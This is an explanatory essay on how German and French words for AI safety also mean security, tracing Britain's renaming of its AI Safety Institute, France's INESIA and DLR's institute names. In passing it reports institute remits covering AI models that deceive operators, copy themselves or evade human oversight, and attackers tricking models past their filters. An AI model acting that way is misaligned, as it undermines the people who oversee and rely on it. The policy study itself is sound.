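# "KI-Sicherheit" and "sécurité de l'IA": how German and French words for AI safety also mean AI security

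## What do safety and security mean, and how do German and French express them?

The ordinary German and French expressions for AI safety, "KI-Sicherheit" and "sécurité de l'IA", also mean AI security. (KI abbreviates *künstliche Intelligenz*, and IA *intelligence artificielle*.) In English, safety roughly concerns the harm a system may do, and security concerns the people who may attack it. German uses one noun, *Sicherheit*, for both. French has two nouns, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but which one means safety and which means security varies by field, so the second noun helps less than one might expect. The ambiguity began to matter in practice when governments put these words into the names of institutes and the texts of laws. For example, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a German journalist can translate both names with the same noun.

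### The English pair

One way to tell the English words apart is by the cause of the harm. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system, typically through failure, poor design or foreseeable misuse. Security is the protection of a system, its data, people or a state against deliberate attack or abuse. The difference matters to engineers because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defences.

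*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the only worry is noise on the line, Alice can append a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something garbled the text. Eve, who alters the message on purpose, may do the same damage as noise, but the checksum is useless against her because she can compute a new one for her altered version. Alice now needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

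Their formal definitions make the same distinction. AI safety is an AI system's ability to avoid unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that it keeps its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (they cannot alter the system) and availability (they cannot shut it down). On this account, a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it and a weakness the adversary can exploit, while a safety problem can arise without an adversary.

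Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, point out that technical standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable or unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. By this definition, a safe car may still crash occasionally. In everyday speech, safety tends to mean the absence of any danger, and Nolte and colleagues found that the German ordinance on autonomous vehicles shifts between the two meanings. The word "safety" can therefore be misunderstood even when no attack is involved.

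Safety and security can also be distinguished by the direction of the harm. In the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight control, the field Bloomfield and Rushby come from, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024). acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, teaches the same distinction to the general public in *Safety & Security*. In its examples, a circular saw should be free of technical flaws so that it does not injure the builder (safety), and a politician's car has bullet-proof windows to keep out harm from outside (security). The same car has airbags and automatic fire extinguishers to protect the passenger from the car (safety). The two aims can conflict, as when an emergency exit that lets people out of a burning building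 may also let burglars in.

Suppose a patient asks a language model an ordinary medical question, and it recommends a dangerous dose because its training data were poor. Nobody attacked the model, and the harm runs from the model to the patient, so this is a safety failure by either test. Now suppose the model works well, but a thief breaks into the developer's servers and copies its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. This is a security failure by either test, because the developer has lost an asset to an adversary and the harm ran from the outside world to the system.

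The thief may then remove the model's safeguards and put it to harmful use, in which case the theft has also caused a safety problem. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), security failures often cause safety harms, but safety also includes harms from plain error, which security would not prevent.

The two tests agree so far, but they give different answers for malicious use, where a person asks an intact model for help with a crime. The test by cause classifies this as security because there is an adversary, while the test by direction classifies it as safety because the harm goes from the system to the public. Lin and colleagues classify by intent, so they count an attacker who tricks a model into bypassing its filters and writing malicious code as a security case. Bloomfield and Rushby want an analysis of AI safety to include harm that rogue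 users trigger as well as harm from the system's own faults. Neither choice is a mistake, but a reader who sees only the word "safety" or "security" cannot tell whether it covers malicious use.

Engineers noticed the problem well before the current wave of AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) wrote about power grids and other critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines have to work together. They observed that the meanings of "security" and "safety" vary considerably from one context to another, and argued that clarifying them early in a design saves time and leaves fewer risks unaddressed. They proposed stating both tests explicitly, and SEMA is named after them (system versus environment, malicious versus accidental).

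In AI, the English words have, if anything, become looser since. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a large survey by an international group of experts, uses "safety" broadly, to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", as Lin and colleagues quote it. It uses "security" more narrowly, to mean resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. In that report, a terrorist using a chatbot is therefore a safety matter, while a terrorist hacking one is a security matter. Lin and colleagues explain the breadth of "safety" by its history. From the mid-2000s, the people who used the term were mainly concerned with protecting humanity from hypothetical, very powerful systems, rather than with hackers. The term kept its broad meaning when the field moved on to ordinary products.

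Industry has not settled the matter either. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both terms inconsistently. Yet its own definition of AI security begins with "ensuring AI accountability", which would not belong there whether safety and security were distinguished by the cause of harm or by its direction. English has separate words for the two concepts, but English speakers often don't distinguish them when discussing AI, so the contrast with German and French is less sharp in practice than the vocabulary suggests.

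### German: one noun and its compounds

*Sicherheit* comes from the adjective *sicher*, which means safe, secure and also certain. German speakers make the noun precise by putting another word in front of it. *Funktionale Sicherheit* is functional safety, the discipline that tries to prevent failures such as a fault in a brake controller from causing a crash. *Betriebssicherheit* is operational safety. *IT-Sicherheit* and *Cybersicherheit* mean security. When KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, warned in a German press release that AI holds dangers for "Daten- und IT-Sicherheit", German readers would have understood this to mean security rather than protection from industrial accidents. Aviation uses *Flugsicherheit* for safety and *Luftsicherheit* for security. In the nuclear field, Germans have a second noun, *Sicherung*, for protection against sabotage and theft.

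"KI-Sicherheit" is less precise than any of these. The first part names what should be *sicher*, but not what the danger is. The same is true of "IT-Sicherheit", but decades of use have fixed its meaning. "KI-Sicherheit" is much newer, so readers can take it to mean security, by analogy with "IT-Sicherheit", or safety, as a translation of "AI safety".

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an institute called the *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* in German, which has had more than one English name. When DLR announced its plans in December 2020, the English release used the name "Institute of Artificial Intelligence Security" (DLR, 2020). In the same release, Anke Kaysser-Pyzalla, who chaired DLR's executive board, said that using AI in aeronautics and transport would depend on proof that it has "the required level of security". An English-speaking aviation engineer would have written "safety",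 since the usual obstacle to putting new technology into an aircraft is showing that it will not cause a crash. The German word behind "security" was almost certainly *Sicherheit*.

By the institute's opening on 22 November 2022, DLR (2022) was using the name "Institute for AI Safety and Security". The change looks more like a corrected translation than a new mission, because the 2020 release had already listed methods for using AI "safely and reliably" in aircraft, spacecraft, power supply and transport among the main aims. DLR's current English presentation, *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, defines "safe" as flawless and reliable in operation, and "secure" as protected from external attacks. It also uses the phrase "operational safety and attack security", which is not quite idiomatic English and reads like a word-for-word translation of *Betriebssicherheit* and *Angriffssicherheit*.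 The older name still appears in the title of *The Institute for AI Security introduces itself*, DLR's page for a short film, although the page's first sentence has "AI Safety and Security". The German name needed no correction, because the single noun *Sicherheit* had covered the whole programme from the start.

The adjective causes the same trouble for translators. DLR translates "Sichere und standardkonforme KI", one of the institute's research fields, as "Safe and standard-compliant AI". The English description of *Sicherer, robuster und nachvollziehbarer Einsatz von KI*, an overview paper from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, uses the phrase "secure, robust and transparent use of AI". Both translations are reasonable, given who made them. But BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* translates the word inconsistently. It calls autonomous driving a "safety-relevant" field in the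 opening paragraph and a "security-relevant" task further down, under a heading about "security-critical areas". The text under that heading is largely about whether a car recognises traffic signs in bad weather, or when the signs are dirty or damaged, and it mentions no attacker. Similarly, fortiss (2020), a Bavarian research institute for software, announced the "first security standard for AI-systems" in an English headline and then described a standard for "safety, compatibility and verifiability".

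These are slips in translating German into English, and in each case an attentive reader can correct them from the surrounding text. When Germans want to mark the difference and no German compound fits, many borrow the English words. DLR's German headline about the institute's founding director, for example, is *Frank Köster zum Professor für AI Safety and Security ernannt*. His chair is at Ruhr University Bochum, whose English announcement, *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security*, gives the same title. "Professor für KI-Sicherheit" would have been correct German, but it would not have shown that the chair covers both safety and security.

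### French: two nouns without a fixed division

French seems to distinguish safety from security more clearly than German does. The French summary in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a book on industrial risk by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, defines *sécurité* as safety, which concerns the risks inherent in dangerous industries, and *sûreté* as security, which concerns threats from outside. It adds that people often confuse the two.

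Much corporate and engineering usage follows this rule. A magazine from INHESJ (2014), a French state institute, uses *sûreté* for what companies do to protect their staff abroad from terrorists and criminals. But the institute's own name was *Institut national des hautes études de la sécurité et de la justice*, where *sécurité* meant policing and public security. The *Glossary* of Techniques de l'Ingénieur, an engineering encyclopedia, also reserves *sûreté* for protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, but makes an exception for nuclear power. Its English version translates *sûreté* as "safety", so the entry defines "safety" as protection against terrorism.

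Nuclear terminology is a major exception. Article L. 591-1 of the French Environment Code defines *sûreté nucléaire* (nuclear safety) as the technical and organisational measures that prevent accidents in nuclear installations or limit their effects. In the same article, *sécurité nucléaire* is the broader term, which includes *sûreté nucléaire*, radiation protection, the fight against malicious acts and civil protection after an accident. It therefore covers both safety and security in the English sense.

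Civil aviation uses the two words the other way round. The EU's aviation safety agency is called the *Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne* in French, while EU Regulation No 300/2008, which covers airport screening and similar measures, sets common rules for the *sûreté de l'aviation civile*. *La notion de sûreté à l'épreuve des spécificités des déplacements aériens* (2018), a doctoral thesis in public law from Bordeaux, examines *sûreté* in this sense in air and rail travel.

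In computing, *sécurité* usually means security, as in the name of France's cybersecurity agency, the *Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information* (ANSSI). *Sûreté de fonctionnement* is the French term for dependability, a group of properties that includes safety and reliability.

| Field | French term nearest to "safety" | French term nearest to "security" |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial risk | sécurité | sûreté |
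| Civil aviation | sécurité aérienne | sûreté de l'aviation civile |
| Nuclear law | sûreté nucléaire | part of sécurité nucléaire |
| Computing | sûreté de fonctionnement (broader) | sécurité informatique |

Researchers writing in French therefore use the two words differently. Piètre-Cambacédès, of the SEMA framework, has used *sûreté* for accidental risks and *sécurité* for malicious ones, the reverse of the rule in the summary of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book. Other engineers use *sécurité* for both and add a qualifier, writing *sécurité-innocuité* ("harmlessness") for safety and *sécurité-immunité* for security.

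French texts also borrow the English word "safety", but this does not settle what *sécurité* means either. *Glossaire Safety Validation* (2021), which the French research institute SystemX compiled for the country's automated-driving programme, uses "safety" in its title and *sécurité* for the same idea in its text. A course at the Université de Toulouse is called *Définitions et Techniques de base de la sécurité et Safety*. Since that title lists "Safety" as something different from *sécurité*, *sécurité* presumably means security there. AI draws people from both car engineering and computing, and they bring both usages with them.

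### Is English the exception?

In the week of the British renaming, the US policy group Center for AI Policy published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). The piece makes the fairly common claim that English is "one of the few languages" that distinguish safety from security. The only other language the piece mentions is Chinese.

As it stands the claim is too strong. French has two nouns. Dutch has *veiligheid* and *beveiliging*, and Dutch speakers use *informatiebeveiliging* for information security. But *veiligheid* by itself also covers a good deal of what English calls security, such as *nationale veiligheid*, national security. So Dutch has a special word for protective measures and a general word that spans both ideas, which puts it somewhere between German and English. A proper answer would take a survey of many languages, and the group cites none. What these few cases suggest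 is that a second word is not especially rare. What does seem harder to find is a pair that speakers divide in the same way in every field, and English only partly qualifies, given what has happened to "AI safety". (Nor does English "security" always involve an enemy. Nobody attacks anyone in "social security".)

Chinese does fit the claim, because *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The most developed proposal for dealing with such a word is also Chinese. Zhao (2026), *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), asks Chinese computer scientists to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. Diplomats already use *anbao* for the protection of people and buildings, and it combines easily with other words, giving *wangluo anbao* for cybersecurity. Zhao also considered *anfang* but rejected it because it makes Chinese readers think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

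The best evidence for the proposal comes from technical terms that contain both English words. "Safety-security co-assurance" is a method in which two teams separately build the case that a system is safe and the case that it is secure, and exchange findings at agreed points. Chinese uses *anquan* for both words, so the term becomes "*anquan-anquan* co-assurance", in effect "safety-safety". "Security-informed safety" loses the distinction in the same way.

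Zhao also gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker argues that it is safe because there is a countermeasure for every hazard the maker has identified. A security threat could defeat this safety argument: an attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives obstacles. Zhao fears that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete and never demand a model of the attacker.

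Zhao answers three objections. The most serious, in Zhao's view, is that usage is too entrenched, since *anquan* already means security in China's Cybersecurity Law, national standards and textbooks. Zhao proposes leaving official titles as they are and having people writing new papers and course materials add *anbao* in their own analysis, with the English word in brackets at first use. Whether the habit lasts will depend on whether it saves people effort.

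Some complain that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term, and Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" did not either. The last objection is that safety and security are too intertwined to be worth separating. Zhao replies that causes and symptoms are intertwined in medicine too, but doctors still need a word for each, and that one cannot study how two things affect each other without being able to name them.

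That last reply is convincing, but the case as a whole rests on argument and constructed examples. Zhao grants that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, but objects that they have to work out which is meant from context every time. Nobody has measured that burden, and it may be small for specialists. French has long had the word *sûreté*, but each field adopted it on its own terms, so a reader still has to know the field to know what the word means. The same could happen to *anbao* if cryptographers adopt it and car makers do not. Even under the dual track, *anbao* would coexist for years with laws and standards that call security *anquan*.

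## What did Britain's renaming change, and what is left of it in German and French?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first one on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, building it from an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in 2024. Its members share resources and evaluate models together (*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Opinio Juris, 2025).

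The British institute, abbreviated AISI under both its names, does research and has no regulatory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot compel companies to share their models, so its pre-release tests depend on the companies' goodwill.

### The remit of 2023

The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It lists four areas for the institute's early tests. One was whether a model could help people commit cybercrime, obtain chemical or biological weapons, or run disinformation campaigns. Another, "societal impacts", included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and trust in institutions. A third, "system safety and security", was how easily determined people could break a model's safeguards. The last was loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators,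 copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, is equally broad. In it, the government promises work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. So "safety" in the original name had a broad meaning, which already included a good deal that an engineer would call security.

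### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, explains the new name by the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples are chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

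The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help the institute assess the most advanced models. The government wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

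All the examples in the press release are cases of malicious use, which counts as security by the test of cause and as safety by the test of direction. The government put weapons and cybercrime under a "safety" institute in 2023 and under a "security" institute in 2025. To that extent it relabelled the same work, and both labels were accurate.

Loss of control doesn't fit the new label so easily. If a model deceives its operators and nobody has attacked it, that is a safety problem by either test, unless one treats the model itself as the adversary. Yet in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the subject is still part of the institute's programme. Kyle said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". None of the press release's examples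 of risks concerns loss of control, so anyone who read only the press release could easily conclude that the institute had dropped it.

### Did the work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, added that the focus had been on security "from the start". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name "better reflects" the priorities that the team had always had.

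For bias, this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 documents, which mention it repeatedly. The best defence of Kyle and Hogarth is that the founding paper was a plan. If the institute's staff spent little time on bias in practice, dropping it would have changed the remit but little of the daily work. The government did not make that argument. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote instead that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding scheme.

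In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and doubted that anyone else had a plan to deal with it. The experts who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) were less sure that much had changed. One of them, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne, said some safety work, such as preventing AI-made child abuse images, seemed to be continuing.

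The Center for AI Policy made a broader criticism, calling the renaming a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" because the harms on the government's list all have a clear perpetrator. A model may also malfunction while running a power grid or a water system, and the group compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is safe. The analogy is good, but the institute did not confine itself to misuse, which weakens the criticism.

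In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf worried that the institute, "under the banner of security", might give military AI only superficial scrutiny and then declare it ready for use. Khlaaf did not object to a narrower remit. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought the institute had always been too narrow. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), it proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

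The institute's next actions mostly support Kyle on loss of control and the critics on bias. Three weeks after Munich, it opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers. The UK government described the fund's subject as "AI security threats" and gave as an example "protecting critical systems from failure", the sort of accident the Center for AI Policy feared the institute would neglect. In May, the trade association techUK (2025) summarised the institute's research agenda, which included autonomous behaviour by models, widespread disruption to society and manipulation of public opinion.

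The institute did not entirely abandon "societal impacts", the area in which its founding paper had included manipulation. It later ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which the journal *Science* published. The AI Security Institute's website features this study beside one on hacking, in which the institute found that the leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The page begins with the aim of making AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

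By the autumn of 2026, loss of control had become central to British policy. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which AISI co-published in October, is mainly about cyber defence, but it also covers "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". At the end of November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), used *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* to warn him about AI systems that improve themselves. "Current safety techniques have significant limitations", they wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

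After the security institute briefed him on the limits of safety techniques, Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its subject as "AI safety". Burnham took office only in July 2026, and some of the emphasis on safety may be new, but the research fund and the agenda of 2025 date from Kyle's time and show the same emphasis. Opinio Juris describes the renaming as part of a British shift "away from AI safety". That is a fair account of the diplomacy of February 2025, but not of the institute's research.

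There is also a third reading, on which the remit grew. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, attributes the new name to "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks". The entry is unreliable on this point. It dates the renaming to January 2025, a month too early, and it treats AI-enabled cyber threats as an addition, although the founding paper had listed cybercrime among the first things to test. Still, MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) also calls the role "broadened", and there is something to it, since the criminal misuse team was new. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

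These disagreements all arose in English, among people who could see both words. Some journalists took "security" to mean computer security. TechRadar's headline was *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, although the government's first example was chemical and biological weapons. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said that the institute would give up its focus on "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime, but Kyle's speech contradicts that. The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, is similar, but the article says the original institute set out to tackle "security risks", and counts loss of control among them.

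### The two names in translation

The German "KI-Sicherheitsinstitut" and the French "Institut de sécurité de l'IA" are each a correct translation of both the old name and the new one. The table gives word-for-word translations of four English phrases from the episode, which are constructed, not quoted from newspapers.

| English | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute | KI-Sicherheitsinstitut wird KI-Sicherheitsinstitut | L'Institut de sécurité de l'IA devient l'Institut de sécurité de l'IA |
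| AI Safety Institute drops "safety" | KI-Sicherheitsinstitut streicht "Sicherheit" | L'Institut de sécurité de l'IA abandonne la "sécurité" |
| AI safety and security | KI-Sicherheit und KI-Sicherheit | la sécurité et la sûreté de l'IA |
| safe, secure and beneficial | sicher, sicher und nützlich | sûre, sécurisée et bénéfique |

The first line is harmless because it is so absurd that a journalist who wrote it would notice at once. "Drops 'safety'" is more likely to mislead. Its German and French versions are grammatical and sound like news, but a reader could take them to mean that the institute had given up security, which is the reverse of what happened. The last two lines are easier to translate into French, which has *sûreté* beside *sécurité* and *sécurisée* (secured) beside *sûre*. A German translator would have to rephrase them, perhaps using *geschützt* (protected) for "secure".

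Translation can weaken arguments as well as names. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe". Carson means that security depends on safety. The natural German version, "Wir können nicht sicher sein, wenn KI unsicher ist", is close to a truism because it uses "sicher" for both ideas.

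The journalist can leave both names in English to show that something changed, but still has to explain the difference, because a reader who looks up the two English words will find *Sicherheit* under both. The textbook distinction by direction of harm would mislead here, because it defines security as protecting the machine. The experts in Axios likewise agreed that "AI security" means protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data. From this definition, a German reader would gather that Britain had told its institute to guard AI companies against hackers. The government mainly meant protecting the country and its citizens from people who use AI to harm them. "Nationale Sicherheit und Kriminalität" (national security and crime) would convey this better than any translation of "AI security".

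French journalists could also use their second noun, *sûreté*, but its meaning varies by field. Someone who follows nuclear usage, where *sûreté* means safety, would write that the "Institut de sûreté de l'IA" had become the "Institut de sécurité de l'IA", while someone used to industrial risk or aviation would write the reverse. Both are defensible translations of the same English headline, but a reader used to the other convention would understand the change backwards. Canada, which has to name its federal bodies in both languages, chose *sécurité* for safety when it named its AI Safety Institute the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. A newspaper that followed Canada and used *sécurité* in Britain's old name would need a less natural word for "security" in the new one.

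The abbreviation AISI doesn't distinguish the old name from the new one either, because "safety" and "security" both start with S. A German article that mentions "das britische KI-Sicherheitsinstitut AISI" in passing is correct for both 2024 and 2026, and its readers can't tell from it that the name changed.

A German or French report can convey most of what changed in substance, because the list of risks, the new police-related work and the exclusion of bias all translate easily, but it loses the political signal. Kyle chose a security conference, in the same week as the Paris summit, to remove the word "safety" from the institute's name, and English-speaking readers understood this as a message even when they disagreed about its meaning. But a German who saw "Sicherheit" both before and after the renaming might have formed a more accurate idea of the institute's research than a Briton who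 read that it had dropped safety. None of this shows what German and French newsrooms actually wrote in February 2025, and finding that out would require collecting their reports.

The American case is easier for translators. In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without replacing it with "security". The change is clear in German because the new name, "Zentrum für KI-Standards und Innovation", no longer contains *Sicherheit*.

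## Does the "sécurité" in INESIA's name mean safety or security?

France opened the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (INESIA) two weeks before Britain took "safety" out of its own institute's name. The *sécurité* in INESIA's name probably means both safety and security. The Economy Ministry seems to have used the word in both senses when it announced the institute, and INESIA's tasks include both. But INESIA's members usually write "security" in English, and the work it presented in December 2026 was mainly about national security.

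### What INESIA does

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, a week before Paris hosted an international AI summit. It is more a partnership than an organisation, because it has no legal personality and its researchers and engineers come from four existing public bodies: ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which has evaluated AI systems for more than 15 years; and PEReN, a centre of expertise on digital regulation at the Economy Ministry. Two government offices steer the work: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which is part of the prime minister's services, and the Economy Ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE).

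LNE (2025) lists three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models and supporting regulation. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, said that INESIA would support regulation by supplying metrics and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act. Those articles cover areas such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. He stressed that this work extends to ordinary AI systems as well as the most advanced ones. Inria was also preparing a project that has little to do with either safety or security, a public ranking of language models in French based partly on questions from the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam.

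In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the *sécurité* and *fiabilité* (reliability) of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This is probably the research programme that Le Voyer had named as one of INESIA's missions, although LaLIST does not mention INESIA.

INESIA held a scientific meeting on 7 December 2026 and published what Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described as its first work. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* divides this work into four strands. In cybersecurity, the researchers measured how far AI models can contribute to an attack on a computer system. In biology and chemistry, they measured what sensitive knowledge the models share. In the strand on information manipulation, they examined where models' answers stand on competing narratives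 in public debate. The remaining strand is about AI agents, but ANSSI's description of it repeats the cybersecurity text word for word, apparently by mistake.

### The case for "security"

SGDSN has "national security" in its name, and its staff coordinate French policy on terrorism, foreign interference and arms exports. ANSSI is one of SGDSN's services, so its membership in INESIA is not independent evidence for the security reading. The other three members are not security bodies, and DGE, which steers INESIA with SGDSN, is there to help French business.

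INESIA's stated purpose is stronger evidence. LNE describes it as "dedicated to ensuring national security in the AI domain", and ANSSI wrote that all the work presented in December 2026 was meant to adapt the state's response to AI's risks for *sécurité nationale*, which can only mean national security. The strands also fit what SGDSN was already doing. For example, its service VIGINUM looks for foreign interference online, and ANSSI expects INESIA's results to help detect foreign information manipulation.

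However, "national security" differs from "AI security" in the engineer's sense. Measuring whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network does not by itself protect the model. It concerns malicious use, which the tests of cause and direction classify differently. The same is true of the work on biology and chemistry. Britain had put both kinds of misuse under "safety" in 2023.

The work on public debate is harder to classify. A model might repeat a foreign government's account of a war because that government flooded the web with it, which makes the government an adversary. If the training data only happened to be one-sided, there is no adversary, and it is a safety problem by either test. A British minister might have called this second case bias, which the AI Security Institute was told to leave alone, whereas the French put the measurement under national security.

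INESIA's members have also worked on security in the narrow sense. At the Paris summit, ANSSI presented *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems. Inria, LNE and PEReN co-signed it, along with two other French bodies and 19 international partners. This work counts as security by either test, since the attacker is outside and the AI system is the target.

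Loss of control is missing from ANSSI's summary, though the British institute kept it in its programme even after being renamed. The strand on agents might include it. If it does not, INESIA's published work is closer than the British institute's to what most people would expect of a "security" institute.

### The case for "safety"

Before INESIA existed, France signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which commended governments for setting up AI safety institutes. Le Voyer called INESIA France's contribution to the network of these institutes.

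This shows that French officials saw INESIA as the counterpart of foreign safety institutes, but it doesn't show that *sécurité* means only safety. Britain stayed in the network after dropping "safety" from its institute's name. In July 2025 the head of South Korea's institute told the news service MLex that, after the British and American name changes, members had discussed renaming the network, but some had opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). By December 2026 ANSSI was describing the network as one of "instituts d'évaluation de l'IA", which avoids both *sécurité* and *sûreté*. Some of the network's work also goes beyond safety in the narrow sense. When its members tested models together in several languages, France supplied the data for the cybersecurity tests, according to InDiplomacy, which credits the French Foreign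 Ministry.

Ministers' talk of trust is weaker evidence, because trust can depend on either safety or security. Chappaz said that the institute would help "to build trust" so that everyone could use AI with confidence. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, likewise presented INESIA as a way to create trust. People trust products that do not hurt them, but they also distrust systems that criminals can break into, and ANSSI put "trust" in the title of a document about cyber risks.

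The evaluation work is more convincing evidence that "sécurité" includes safety. LNE's first mission is to test whether models are reliable and perform well, and an unreliable model can do harm without any attacker. The AI Act work also goes well beyond security, although cybersecurity is one of the requirements it covers.

Le Voyer's comparison of INESIA with other institutes suggests that French officials used *sécurité* to mean safety. In the English version of the interview, Le Voyer said that INESIA differs from the other institutes in the network because it "does not address only the security challenges of AI". Nearly all of those institutes were "safety" institutes at the time. The French original probably had *sécurité* here. If so, Le Voyer was using the word to mean AI safety, and the translator rendered it as "security".

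### Was the name meant to cover both?

The best evidence is a pair of English sentences that are almost certainly translations of one French sentence containing *sécurité*. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), which quotes the Economy Ministry at length, describes INESIA as working with other countries to "promote security, inclusiveness and trust in AI". LNE's account lists the same countries but gives the aim as "to promote safety, inclusivity and trust in AI".

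LNE's translation is better. The French announcement placed INESIA in line with the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which governments called for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", and the sentence echoes that phrase. But the ministry also wrote that the institute would guarantee "national security in this field", where *sécurité* has to mean security. The ministry therefore seems to have used the word in both senses in one announcement, perhaps without noticing, because the French word covers both.

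In a third passage, *sécurité* could mean either safety or security. The ministry wanted tools to guarantee the technology's *sécurité* so that people could use it in sensitive sectors "such as medicine, education, industry and information". A hospital buying a diagnostic system will want to know whether it makes dangerous mistakes and whether someone can tamper with it. "Safety" is probably the more natural translation for medicine and education, but "security" may be for information, given the government's worries about foreign interference.

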